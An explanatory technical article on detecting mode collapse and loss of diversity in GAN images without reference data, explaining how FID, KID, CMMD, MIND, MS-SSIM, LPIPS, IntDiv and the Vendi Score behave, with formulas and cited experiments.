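# Measuring mode collapse and diversity in GAN images without reference data, compared with FID

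## Mode collapse, diversity and reference data

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that learn to produce new images resembling a set of training images. GANs were introduced in 2014 and for some years produced the most realistic synthetic images available. Their best-known fault is mode collapse, in which a GAN produces images that can be convincing but are nearly all alike. The standard score for generated images, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), compares them with a reference set of real images. This is a sensible test when a suitable reference set exists. Without one, researchers have to judge variety from the generated images themselves, and several "reference-free" scores do this.

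### How a GAN makes images, and why they can come out alike

A GAN's generator is the network that turns a list of random numbers, the latent vector z, into an image, G(z). *Overview of the ImageCLEFmedical 2026 GANs task* (Andrei, Constantin and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical set-up, in which a GAN turns 128 independent standard normal numbers into a synthetic CT slice of the lungs. After training, the generator is a fixed function that always gives the same image for the same z, so all variety in the output must come from variety in z. A collapsed generator produces the same image, or nearly the same image, from very different values of z.

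The other network, the discriminator, takes in an image and outputs a number D between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the image is real. Each training step uses a batch of real images and a batch of generated ones. It adjusts the discriminator so that D rises on the real batch and falls on the generated batch, and it adjusts the generator so that D rises on the generated batch. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) compares the pair to a counterfeiter and the police. In the original version, both adjustments act on one quantity, in opposite directions:

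min over G, max over D:  E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here x is a real image and E stands for an average. If both networks have enough capacity, the game is at equilibrium when the generator's images follow the same distribution as the training images and D equals one half everywhere.

Practical training often misses that point, possibly because the formula's second term averages over individual generated images without comparing them with each other. For any fixed discriminator, the best generator therefore maps every z to the single image with the highest D. When D falls for that image, the generator shifts to another, and the cycle repeats. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* reproduces an example on toy data made of several clusters, in which the generator produced one cluster at a time and cycled between them without ever covering them all at once. Goodfellow attributes this to the order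 of optimisation. A generator that has to do well against the best possible discriminator must match the whole distribution, whereas one that responds only to the current discriminator can succeed by producing a single image that the discriminator rates as real. Training both networks at once does not clearly favour either order.

Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (2025), give a related explanation of mode collapse. If a single boundary separates all the real images from all the generated ones, the usual loss rewards a generator for moving its images just past that boundary, wherever they land. Their paired loss scores each generated image relative to a real one. They tested it on Stacked MNIST, where each image combines three handwritten digits, one per colour channel, giving 1,000 equally common types. With the same stabilising penalties, a small GAN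 produced 693 types using the classic loss and all 1,000 using the paired loss. GANs tend to collapse, but some avoid it without special help. Metz and colleagues, in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016), found that reasonably sized models covered all 1,000 types even without the remedy they were proposing.

Diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it step by step, have replaced GANs as the main way to make images (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration*). GANs are still faster, since they need one pass through the network where the original diffusion design needed 1,000 and later samplers need tens. They can also still compete on the standard benchmark. *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs* (Hyun, Lee and Heo, 2026) reports an FID of 1.56 (lower is better) for a one-pass GAN on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.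 More often, the discriminator is now one component of a diffusion system, usually used to train the decoder that turns compressed codes into pixels or to "distill" a slow model into a fast one (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion*). Alibaba's two-step image generator is an example of distillation (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026, *High-Fidelity Two-Step Image Generation via Teacher-Aligned End-to-End Distillation*). Medical imaging researchers also still train standalone GANs.

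### Kinds of collapse

A mode is a distinct type of output in a distribution. For example, each of the ten digits can count as a mode in a set of handwritten digits, and a style of face can count as one in a set of portraits.

Mode dropping means that the generator never, or almost never, produces some types of image found in the training data. A GAN trained on all ten digits that never draws a 4 or a 7 has dropped two modes. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Diagnosis and Calibration on GAN Intra-Mode Collapse*, call this inter-mode collapse. A generator can produce a type only once in many thousands of images, and a simple count of types would still include it. Tests on Stacked MNIST therefore usually report both how many types appear and how far the generated images are from an even spread across types.

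In intra-mode collapse, every type of image appears, but the images within each type vary little. For example, a GAN might generate all ten digits, but each in a single handwriting. Near-duplicates are images that differ only in trivial ways, such as the same face with slightly different backgrounds. Wu and colleagues also treat a repeated face as intra-mode collapse, and they track personal identity because nobody can list all the classes of face. According to the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, complete collapse to one image is rare, but partial collapse is common, for instance when several images share a colour scheme or show one dog from different angles.

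The distinction between these kinds depends on how a mode is defined. If each handwriting style counts as a mode, a generator with one style per digit has dropped many modes. A digit classifier would detect the missing 4 but not the missing handwriting styles. Usage in the literature is also loose. Huang and colleagues note that mode collapse and mode dropping are technically distinct, then use the terms interchangeably for any failure to cover the training data.

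### Variety, realism and coverage

Three properties of a set of generated images are easy to confuse. Fidelity is how realistic the individual images are. Diversity, in the sense of internal variety, is how much the images differ from one another. Coverage is how much of a target distribution, normally that of the real data, the images reach. Only internal variety can be defined without a target distribution. The table describes three hypothetical generators whose training data contain all ten digits in many people's handwriting.

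| Output of the generator | Fidelity | Internal variety | Coverage of the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only threes, in a thousand different hands | High | Moderate | Low: nine digits missing |
| All ten digits, each in one hand | High | Low: in effect ten images | All the digits, few of the handwritings |
| Neat letters of the alphabet, in many hands | Low, as digits | High | None |

In *Random Network Distillation as a Diversity Metric*, Fowl, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) insist on separating quality from diversity, so that a GAN that produces a large variety of unrealistic images gets a high diversity score and one that repeats a few perfect images does not.

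Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025), in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, used real photographs to reduce coverage without reducing fidelity. They took CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, as both the "real" and the "synthetic" set, and gradually replaced nine of the classes in the synthetic set with more pictures of the tenth. Every picture was still genuine, so fidelity should have stayed near its maximum while coverage fell, but two existing fidelity scores also dropped. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, ran a longer list of such checks on paired fidelity and coverage scores. Every score failed many of them, so current scores do not yet measure the two concepts cleanly.

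Räisä and colleagues, like much of the field, use "diversity metrics" to mean measures of how much of the real distribution the synthetic images cover. Two papers that both report "diversity" may therefore be reporting different quantities. *CADMA* (2026) points out a further ambiguity in scores such as FID, which reduce the whole comparison to one number. When one model beats another, readers cannot tell from that number whether the gain is in fidelity, diversity or both.

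### Putting a number on likeness

Any measure of variety needs a way to decide how similar two images are. Comparing them pixel by pixel works badly. Fowl and colleagues observe that two frames of television static are far apart by this measure but look the same to a viewer.

Most scores therefore compare embeddings. An embedding is the vector of features that a neural network, the encoder, assigns to an image, and images with similar content should receive similar vectors. The choice of encoder determines which differences between images affect the score. For example, Wu and colleagues used a face-recognition network, which gives similar vectors to portraits of the same person. Naeem and colleagues report in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020) that an encoder with random weights can be a better choice than one trained on ImageNet when the images are very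 unlike ordinary photographs.

A kernel turns a pair of embeddings into a similarity, here equal to 1 for identical images. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, which Ospanov, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Scalable Reference-Free Evaluation of Generative Models*, define as

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²)

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two embeddings and σ sets the bandwidth, that is, how far apart they must be to count as different. Take two images at distance 1. With σ = 1 their similarity is about 0.61. With σ = 5 it is 0.98, and the images count as practically the same; with σ = 0.2 it is below 0.00001, and they count as unrelated. The same pair can thus look like a duplicate or like two separate types, depending on one setting. Computing the kernel for every pair in a batch gives a table of similarities, the kernel matrix, from which the Vendi Score derives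 an effective number of distinct types.

Researchers can test whether a score responds to diversity by using latent truncation to control how diverse the generated images are. Truncation draws the latent vector z from a narrower range than the one used in training. The resulting images are more alike, but they also look better, and the usual intuition is that this is because similar latent vectors came up more often during training. Fowl and colleagues used the same generator, BigGAN (a well-known GAN trained on ImageNet), to produce images of academic gowns at truncation settings of 0.02, 0.5 and 1.0, then checked whether their score ranked the three sets correctly by diversity.

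### Working without a reference

A reference-based score compares generated samples with a set of real samples. A reference-free score omits that set but often still depends on other outside information. Counting the types in Stacked MNIST requires a trained digit classifier and the knowledge that there are 1,000 possible combinations. A test that estimates a generator's range from the duplicates in a batch has relied on people to identify matching images. Scores based on embeddings usually depend on an encoder trained on a large dataset, which affects the differences the scores capture. Ospanov and colleagues call the Inception Score implicitly reference-based, even though it needs no real images at the time of measurement, because it relies on the labels and confidence levels of a classifier trained on ImageNet. A randomly initialised encoder avoids this dependence, but its features have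 not been fitted to what people notice.

Ospanov and colleagues accept that comparison with a large test set or a comprehensive collection like ImageNet is often desirable when that data fits the task. In other settings such data may be unavailable, and privacy is the clearest reason. Patients usually consent to the use of their records for their own care but not for research at large, as Andrei and colleagues note, and a GAN's training images may be confidential or no longer exist. Wu and colleagues add the case of a model sold as a program or an online service, where customers can only draw images from it. Fowl and colleagues imagine two companies with face generators trained on separate proprietary collections. An outsider who wants to know which generator gives more varied faces has neither collection. In such cases, whether a reference is available depends on who is measuring. The organisers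 of the lung-scan competition, for example, hold the real scans and do compute an FID.

A different problem arises when the training data exist but are a poor reference for diversity. Single-image GANs learn from one picture and rearrange its patches into new ones. Users want more variety than the source contains, so closeness to it can mean failure as much as success. Ospanov and colleagues show a similar problem with a diffusion model, Stable Diffusion XL. They generated one set of ordinary elephants and another of elephants in many colours, and used ImageNet's photographs of Indian elephants as the reference. The coloured set was visibly more varied. FID and two coverage-type scores did not reflect this, while the Vendi Score and a related reference-free score rose. Medical augmentation has a similar aim. *Do Synthetic Brain MRIs Reliably Improve Tumour Classification?* (2026) adds GAN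 images to real scans in the hope of useful extra variation, but warns that duplicate-like patterns can hurt the classifier instead.

A score computed from generated images alone cannot determine whether a generator has dropped modes from its training data, whichever encoder or kernel it uses. Suppose a generator produces the digits 0 to 7 in good variety. It has dropped two modes if its training set held all ten digits, but none if the set held only 0 to 7. The generated images are identical in the two cases, so the score is too. Telling the cases apart requires the real data or at least a list of the digits that should appear.

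Repetition is easier to detect, since a thousand copies of one face are alike whatever the training set contained. Whether milder repetition is a fault still depends on the training data. Wu and colleagues count 6,217 celebrities among the 30,000 portraits in the CelebA-HQ dataset, some with as many as 28 pictures, and no repeated person among the 70,000 portraits in the FFHQ dataset. A generator that occasionally repeats a person may therefore be reproducing CelebA-HQ accurately, but the same output would be a loss of variety if the generator had been trained on FFHQ.

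## What FID measures and which kinds of collapse it misses

*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel et al., 2017) introduced FID because its predecessor, the Inception Score, did not use real images. FID was still the dominant benchmark for image generation in November 2026, according to *CADMA*. Collapse usually worsens a generator's FID, but the size of the change depends on the kind of collapse and is sometimes too small to notice.

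### Computing FID

The FID calculation starts with Inception-V3, a network trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Its last layer before classification represents each image as an embedding of 2,048 numbers. Each number measures how strongly one learned feature is present, averaged over an 8-by-8 grid of positions, so the embedding contains little information about where in the image the feature occurs.

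Heusel and colleagues embedded every training image and 50,000 generated ones. They then reduced each set to two summaries. The mean is a list of 2,048 averages and marks the centre of the cloud of embeddings. The covariance is a table of 2,048 by 2,048 numbers; its diagonal holds the variance of each feature, and the other entries record how pairs of features vary together. With m and C for the generated images, and m_r and C_r for the reference images, the score is

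FID = ‖m − m_r‖² + Tr(C + C_r − 2(C C_r)^½)

The term ‖m − m_r‖² is the squared distance between the two centres. It grows when the generated images have, on average, more or less of some feature than the real ones.

The other term compares the spreads of the two sets of embeddings. The trace, Tr, adds up a matrix's diagonal, so Tr(C) is the total variance of the generated embeddings and Tr(C_r) is that of the reference. The matrix (C C_r)^½ gives C C_r when multiplied by itself, and it captures the variation that the two sets share. If the covariances are equal, this matrix is C and the term is zero. If the two sets vary in entirely separate directions, the matrix is zero and the term is the sum of their total variances.

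With a single feature, the covariances are just the squared standard deviations s² and s_r². Since s² + s_r² − 2s·s_r = (s − s_r)², the formula becomes

FID = (m − m_r)² + (s − s_r)²

FID is the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between two Gaussians, which is the smallest average squared distance that points must move to turn one Gaussian into the other. Two distributions are identical if every function in a rich enough family, such as all polynomials of the features, has the same average under both. Heusel and colleagues kept only polynomials of degree one and two "for practical reasons", which amounts to keeping the mean and the covariance. They then assumed the embeddings were Gaussian, though real embeddings need not be, because a Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given mean and covariance and so adds the least further structure.

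### What lost variety does to the score

A generator that always produces the same image has zero covariance, so its FID is ‖m − m_r‖² + Tr(C_r). Even if that image's embedding lies exactly at the mean of the real ones, the FID equals the total variance of the reference set, Tr(C_r). In a partial collapse where all the embeddings shrink towards their mean, leaving deviations a fraction c of their original size, the covariance becomes c²C_r and the spread term of FID becomes (1 − c)² Tr(C_r). Halving the deviations therefore adds a quarter of the reference variance to FID, while a 10% reduction adds only 1% of it.

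*What FID Hides* (Chen, 2026) reports a loss of diversity that FID detected and one that it missed. In the first test, Chen narrowed the latent truncation of StyleGAN2-ADA, a 2020 GAN trained here on the FFHQ portraits, in steps and used the model's own untruncated output as the reference. Two independent untruncated batches scored 6.0 against each other, and FID rose to 7.0 at a truncation setting of 0.9, 22.1 at 0.7 and 57.9 at 0.5. In the second test, Chen took embeddings of real photographs and shrank their spread by a tenth. FID fell from 19.50 to 19.43, so in that sample the less varied set scored marginally better.

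Chen also used FID as a statistical test, with 200 images in each set and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The test detected a 5% shrinkage of CIFAR-10 embeddings in only 8% of trials. It detected the absence of two of the ten classes in 93% of trials, more often than any of the seven other methods compared.

Whole missing classes are easier to detect because removing them usually shifts the mean as well as the covariance, though both shifts can be small. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation*, sorted embeddings of music, audio and images into ten clusters, then deleted half of the cluster whose loss moved the overall mean least. Every method they tried, including a test based on the Fréchet distance, had a low detection rate. Dropping an unusual type of image is therefore more likely to raise FID than dropping a type close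 to the average of the others.

The original tests of FID did not address collapse directly, because none of them removed variety from the images. Heusel and colleagues altered CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, in six ways at increasing strengths. Five of the changes damaged individual pictures by adding Gaussian noise, blurring them, placing five black rectangles on each, swirling parts of them, or turning up to 30% of the pixels black or white. The sixth replaced up to 75% of the portraits with ImageNet photographs. FID rose steadily in all six tests, while the Inception Score fluctuated, stayed flat or moved the wrong way.

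In *Evaluation Metrics for Conditional Image Generation*, Benny, Galanti and colleagues (2020) simulated collapse using real handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. In one experiment, they repeatedly cut the pool of pictures for a single digit to two thirds of its previous size, until less than 2% remained. In another, they completely collapsed all ten digits, one by one. They compared FID with a within-class version, which compares generated threes with real threes, fours with fours and so on, then averages the ten results. Both used features from a small digit classifier instead of Inception-V3. FID reacted less than the within-class version when the collapse affected particular classes.

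Benny and colleagues explain that collapse inside a class reduces the variance there but hardly moves the class average. Suppose a feature has variance 1, half from differences between digits and half from differences within each digit. If one digit in ten collapses to its own average, the overall variance falls to 0.95, and the one-feature formula gives an FID of (1 − √0.95)², or about 0.0006. The within-class score is 0.5 for that digit and zero for the other nine, so its average is 0.05, nearly eighty times the FID.

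The within-class version requires a class label for every image, so it does not work for a collection such as FFHQ, which has no natural list of classes. It also divides the sample into smaller groups, which makes the covariances unstable. Benny and colleagues worked around this by comparing ten randomly chosen MNIST features at a time and averaging 100 such runs.

### Different faults with the same score

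The one-feature formula also shows why an FID value alone does not identify what is wrong with a generator. The table compares five generators that output single numbers against a standard normal reference (mean 0, standard deviation 1).

| Generated numbers | Mean | Standard deviation | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, shifted by 0.3 with full spread | 0.3 | 1 | 0.09 |
| Normal, centred but with less spread | 0 | 0.7 | 0.09 |
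| Normal, centred but with more spread | 0 | 1.3 | 0.09 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Only +1 and −1, equally often | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both generators score 0.09, although the shifted one has lost no variety and the one with standard deviation 0.7 has lost 30% of its spread. With 2,048 features, a shift in the mean and a loss of spread can be interchangeable in this way across thousands of directions at once. Publishing the mean and spread terms separately would remove only some of the ambiguity, because blur, noise and other faults of individual images also change the covariance.

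The generator with standard deviation 1.3 is *more* varied than the reference but gets the same penalty. FID measures distance from the reference, so its spread term is smallest when the generated images vary exactly as much as the reference images, and it grows when they vary more or less. This is reasonable when the goal is to reproduce the training distribution. Fowl and colleagues object that it assumes the training data is sufficient, which is plainly wrong for single-image GANs. The penalty also helps explain the FID result for the multicoloured elephants.

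Chen found the same ambiguity in a working image generator, the diffusion model DiT-XL/2. Its guidance setting controls how strictly the output follows the requested class, and higher values generally make images more realistic and less varied. Of the values 1, 2, 4 and 8, FID was lowest at 2 and rose on either side. At 1 the images were diffuse and often unrealistic. At 8 they had collapsed, and recall, which estimates how much of the real data the samples cover, was down to 0.025. A reader could not distinguish these two problems from FID alone.

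A gain in fidelity can completely mask a loss of variety in the FID score. Using BigGAN and real photographs from ten ImageNet classes, Chen found that FID was lowest at a truncation setting of 0.8 and rose only under stronger truncation. Someone choosing the setting by FID would have accepted some loss of diversity in exchange for better-looking images. That trade may be worthwhile, but the score does not reveal it.

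### What the mean and covariance leave out

The last row of the table shows a more basic failure. A generator that produces only +1 and −1 has an FID of zero against a reference with a continuous range of values, because the two distributions have the same mean and variance and FID compares only those.

With more features, a small set of repeated points can still match a distribution's mean and covariance. In two dimensions, three equally common points can form an equilateral triangle centred on the origin, with each corner √2 away from it. Their mean is zero and their variance is 1 in every direction, as in a standard normal distribution. In d dimensions, the corresponding shape is a regular simplex with d + 1 corners, and stretching and shifting it can produce any mean and covariance. Inception-V3 has 2,048 features, so 2,049 suitable embeddings could in principle bring FID to zero. In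 a batch of 50,000 images, each embedding would appear about 24 times.

Berthet, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MIND*, give a different construction that is easy to compute and needs at most 4,096 points. For each principal direction of the reference covariance, they place one point on each side of the mean and choose how often each pair occurs so that the variances match the reference. The matching distributions can also be continuous. Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking FID*, compare a single round Gaussian with a mixture of four smaller ones, centred above, below, left and right of the origin (described in their supplementary material). *FLD+* (2024) also uses such a pair and notes that the Fréchet distance between the two is zero when their overall means and covariances match, although one has a single cluster and the other has four.

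A real generator may be unable to exploit this, because a point in the embedding space need not correspond to any image. Inception-V3 replaces negative activations with zero, so none of its 2,048 averages can be negative, but points calculated from a mean and a covariance can easily have negative coordinates. Berthet and colleagues' points are also extreme, because each lies as far from the mean as a typical image does overall, but with the whole deviation concentrated in one direction. If the points must be embeddings of actual images, Carathéodory's theorem guarantees only a match with at most about 2.1 million points of unequal weight, which does not help with a batch of 50,000. A smaller set of real images might come close, but the theorem does not guarantee it. A GAN also normally learns from its discriminator, which does not directly train it to match Inception-V3's averages.

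Worthless images can get a very good FID if they are optimised to match the feature statistics that FID compares. Chen started from 512 images of noise and adjusted their pixels until their Inception mean and covariance approached those of an ImageNet sample. The result still looked like noise, but it had an FID of 24.7, while a separate set of real ImageNet photographs scored 58.6 against the same sample. Both figures are high because the sets are small. A repeat on CIFAR-10 gave 31.1 for the noise and 76.0 for real pictures. The optimisation relied on direct access to both the reference statistics and the Inception network, and the experiment does not show that a trained GAN has ever collapsed to a few thousand outputs and kept an FID near zero.

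### The influence of ImageNet classes

FID can also mislead in more ordinary conditions, because of what Inception-V3 learned to recognise. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) added single images to a set of 49,999 others and traced which regions of each added image most influenced FID. ImageNet has no class for people or faces. In generated portraits, the influential regions were mostly outside the face and coincided with the object the network predicted, such as a seat belt, a bow tie or a graduation cap. In generated images of cats, which do have ImageNet classes, the regions covered the animal much better.

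They then tried to lower FID without improving the images. They first selected generated images so that Inception-V3's top predicted classes, such as "seat belt" and "bow tie", occurred as often as they did for real images. This cut FID by about 10% on most of the five datasets tested. For a stronger version, they generated 250,000 images with StyleGAN2, weighted them to minimise FID, and drew 50,000 images according to those weights. FID fell from 5.30 to 1.78 on FFHQ, and by 72%, from 12.96 to 3.59, on a dataset of places. The resampled images looked no clearly better, although an FID improvement that large should be obvious to the eye.

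To check, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues recomputed the Fréchet distance with features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. On FFHQ this version fell by only 4%, against 66% for the original, so most of the apparent progress was specific to ImageNet-type features. The images were also drawn with replacement, so the same image could come up more than once. Even with equal weights, about 4,700 of the 50,000 draws would, on average, repeat an earlier one, and unequal weights make repeats more common. FID therefore fell by two thirds even though the set must have contained thousands of exact duplicates.

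This can happen by accident. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared StyleGAN2 with Projected FastGAN, a GAN whose discriminator uses a network already trained on ImageNet, on FFHQ. At similar FID and recall, Projected FastGAN produced many more distorted faces, and the CLIP-based distance correctly favoured StyleGAN2. Their explanation is that the discriminator passed information about ImageNet classes to the generator, which then reproduced those aspects of the training data especially well. FID could also understate a loss of diversity if a generator's faces became less varied while its hats, collars and backgrounds stayed varied, though Kynkäänniemi and colleagues did not test this.

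Kynkäänniemi and colleagues do not recommend giving up FID. Large values are a fairly reliable sign of a failed training run, and the score works well for tracking one model as it trains or comparing small changes in its settings. This assessment is based partly on the experience of people who had together trained more than 10,000 models. Comparisons by FID are riskiest when the models differ substantially in design or training.

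### Replacing the features or the distance

Researchers can change FID's encoder, which supplies the image features, separately from its distance, which compares the features of real and generated images. Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, found that the encoder mattered much more to how models ranked. They asked over 1,000 people to tell real images from the output of 41 generators. People found the best diffusion models more realistic than GANs on most datasets, but FID often ranked the GANs higher. Using other distances with the same encoder gave essentially the same ranking. Replacing the Inception-V3 encoder with DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels, removed the disagreement with people's judgments. The human test covered only realism, so it does not show that DINOv2 is better at detecting collapse.

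Changing the encoder also doesn't stop FID from relying on means and covariances. Chen drew artificial embeddings from a Gaussian fitted to CIFAR-10 features from DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2. These embeddings scored 33.9 against the reference, while embeddings of real held-out images scored 76.5.

The main alternative distance is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It is the average kernel similarity among real images plus the average among generated images, minus twice the average between the two sets. The Kernel Inception Distance (KID), from 2018, applies MMD to Inception features with a cubic kernel, (1 + x·y/d)³, where d is the number of features. KID makes no Gaussian assumption, and its estimates are unbiased, meaning correct on average at any sample size. *M3-Score* (2026), a paper on evaluating synthetic radiology images, describes KID as far more reliable than FID for the small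 samples typical of medicine.

An unbiased score can still be insensitive to lost variety. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski show that KID equals

(3/d)‖Δ₁‖² + (3/d²)‖Δ₂‖² + (1/d³)‖Δ₃‖²

where Δ₁ is the difference in means and Δ₂ and Δ₃ are the differences in the averages of all products of two and of three features. Differences in spread enter through Δ₂ and Δ₃, which have much smaller weights, and at realistic sample sizes random variation can swamp them. With 780 samples on each side, KID's kernel detected a 10% contraction of Inception embeddings in 4 of 20 runs. A Gaussian kernel, with its bandwidth set to the median distance between samples, detected it in all 20. KID's kernel was also the only one of their configurations to miss an intra-mode collapse in which every point moved towards the centre of its cluster. And because KID depends only on averages up to the third degree, it too gives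 zero for the points +1 and −1 against a standard normal.

Jayasumana and colleagues propose CMMD, which changes both parts of FID by using CLIP embeddings and MMD with a Gaussian kernel. With unlimited data, this MMD is zero only when the two distributions of embeddings are identical. In practice, how well it detects a difference depends on the kernel's bandwidth, σ. For a distribution split equally between +1 and −1, compared with a standard normal, the squared MMD is about 0.04 with σ = 1 but only about 0.000002 with σ = 5, which is too small to detect in an ordinary sample. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski show that at wide bandwidths the score depends mainly on the difference in means.

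Berthet and colleagues propose a replacement for FID, called MIND, that does not use kernels. It projects both sets of embeddings onto a random direction, sorts the two lists of values, and averages the squared differences between entries of the same rank. The score is the average over 100 to 1,000 directions, multiplied by a factor that brings it into FID's usual range. For data split equally between +1 and −1, compared with a standard normal, the unscaled value is about 0.40. They report that MIND with 5,000 images can replace FID with 50,000. They tested it on stages of a model's training, blur, faint squares added to images, and mixtures of two datasets, but not on lost variety. In Chen's comparison, MIND detected the 5% shrinkage in 18% of trials, compared with 8% for FID, and the two missing classes in 83%, compared with 93% for FID.

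Chen's proposal, ZID, indicates whether generated images vary too little or too much. It compares how similar the generated images are to one another with how similar the real images are to one another. In Chen's tests, it detected the 5% shrinkage in 97% of trials and the missing classes in 85%. It also classed the diffusion model's output as too varied at a guidance of 1 and not varied enough at 2, 4 and 8. However, ZID is new, and these tests are its author's own.

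None of these proposals had displaced FID by late 2026, and some researchers now report several distances together. *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* (2026) reports FID, KID, CMMD and a Fréchet distance on DINOv2 features. Its own method had the lowest DINOv2 distance in all nine settings and the lowest CMMD in eight. The exception involved a generator that works in a space built on DINOv2 features, and the paper treats CMMD as the more independent of the two scores for that generator. As with Projected FastGAN, a model that shares features with its evaluation network can score better than the quality of its images warrants.

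## Detecting repeated and near-identical images

The simplest checks for repetition either average the similarity of many pairs of generated images or search a batch for duplicates.

### Averaging over pairs

With a kernel k that equals 1 for identical images, the internal diversity (IntDiv) of n images is

IntDiv = 1 − (1/n²) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where the sum runs over all pairs, including each image paired with itself. If a set holds m equally common types that have nothing in common, IntDiv is 1 − 1/m. Two types give 0.5, ten give 0.9, a hundred give 0.99 and a thousand give 0.999. A GAN that fell from 1,000 types to 100 would lose 90% of its types but less than 1% of its score.

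Friedman and Dieng (2023) point out in *The Vendi Score* that IntDiv also ignores correlations between features. Suppose two images have similarity 1 if they share both shape and colour, 0.5 if they share only one, and 0 if they share neither. A set with equal numbers of red circles and blue squares has an IntDiv of 0.5. A set with equal numbers of all four combinations of those shapes and colours also scores 0.5, although it has twice as many types of image.

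For images, an early choice of similarity function was multi-scale structural similarity (MS-SSIM), which engineers had designed to measure how much compression damages a picture. *Evaluating the Quality and Diversity of DCGAN-based Generatively Synthesized Diabetic Retinopathy Imagery* (2022) gives it as

MS-SSIM(a, b) = I_M^α · Π C_j^β · S_j^γ

The product runs over M versions of the two images, from fine to coarse. At each scale, C compares contrast and S compares structure, meaning the pattern of light and dark. I compares brightness, but only at the coarsest scale. The exponents set the weight of each comparison. Identical images score 1, and unrelated ones usually score close to 0.

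In *Conditional Image Synthesis with Auxiliary Classifier GANs*, Odena, Olah and Shlens (2016) applied MS-SSIM to AC-GAN, a GAN that generates images of a requested class. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, they averaged the score over 100 random pairs of generated images. The mean across classes was 0.18, compared with 0.05 for real photographs. The least varied class of real photographs scored 0.25, and 847 of the generated classes scored lower. This standard is lenient because a generated class could meet it while being much less varied than real photographs of the same class.

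The score was more useful for monitoring training. It tended to fall for classes the model learned successfully and rose for those that collapsed. Odena and colleagues admitted to "abusing" a measure meant for comparing two versions of one picture, so they compared only images of the same class to stay closer to its intended use.

Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) uses a neural network's features instead of a fixed formula for contrast and structure. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) introduced it after finding that such features matched people's judgements of similarity much better than the older formulas did. Despite its name, LPIPS is a distance, so a higher average means more variety. *Optical Flow for Video Super-Resolution* (2022) writes it as

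D(a, b) = Σ_l 1/(H_l W_l) Σ_h,w ‖w_l ⊙ (F_l,hw(a) − F_l,hw(b))‖²

Here F_l,hw(a) is the list of normalised activations that image a produces at position h, w in layer l. The calculation subtracts one image's activations from the other's, scales each channel by a learned weight w_l, and squares the result. It then averages over the layer's H_l × W_l positions and sums the averages across layers. *AEROBLADE* (2024) describes a version that uses five layers of VGG16, an ImageNet classifier. Because the calculation compares activations at matching positions, a mirrored or shifted copy of an image can count as different.

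Researchers have often used LPIPS for GANs that turn one image into another, such as a sketch into a photograph, where a single input should allow many outputs. *Multimodal Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation* (2018) averaged LPIPS over 19 pairs of outputs for each of 100 inputs. *Toward Multimodal Image-to-Image Translation* (2017) reported an average LPIPS of 0.110 for its BicycleGAN model and 0.262 for random real images. Outputs that share an input should be more alike than unrelated photographs, so the gap between these two scores does not measure collapse.

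All these averages are cheap. The retinopathy study used 354 pairs of synthetic images and compared the result with 354 pairs of real ones.

### How an average hides duplicates

Suppose 5% of a GAN's output is a single repeated image. Then only one random pair in 400 consists of two copies of it (0.05² = 0.0025), so these duplicates raise the average similarity by at most 0.0025. A sample of 100 pairs has only a 22% chance of including any such pair.

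*StackGAN++* (2017) reports that its first model, trained on photographs of birds, had two small collapsed modes of nonsensical images, while its second had none. Yet the first model had the better (lower) MS-SSIM score, 0.0945 against 0.1311, and its score was also better than the real photographs' 0.1007. The collapsed modes became obvious only when the researchers arranged thousands of generated images on a two-dimensional map that placed similar ones together. This method also needs no reference set, but it requires a person to inspect the map.

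Karras et al. (2017), in *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation*, found that MS-SSIM reliably detects large collapses but not lost variation in colour or texture. They averaged it over 10,000 pairs of generated celebrity faces. When they cut the training batch from 64 images to 16, the pictures became visibly unnatural and the score rose from 0.28 to 0.41. Their baseline and their much better final model scored almost the same, 0.285 and 0.283. MS-SSIM compares the outputs only with each other, so it cannot detect improvements in realism.

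The clearest example of hidden duplicates comes from chemistry. Friedman and Dieng used a standard chemical similarity function to compare the structures of 2,500 molecules from each of eight generators and from the original dataset. The table gives scores for some of these samples, including the one from a hidden Markov model, a simple statistical model of sequences. The Vendi Score, an effective number computed from the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix, uses the same similarities as IntDiv.

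| Source of the molecules | IntDiv | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|
| N-gram model | 0.874 | 479.8 |
| Combinatorial generator | 0.873 | 536.9 |
| Hidden Markov model | 0.871 | 250.9 |
| Adversarial autoencoder | 0.859 | 501.1 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.856 | 475.3 |
| Original dataset | 0.855 | 403.9 |

The hidden Markov model ranked third by IntDiv but last, by a wide margin, on the Vendi Score. A similarity matrix for 250 of its molecules supported the low Vendi Score, showing several clusters of identical or nearly identical molecules. IntDiv, which averages over pairs, stayed high because most pairs were still very different.

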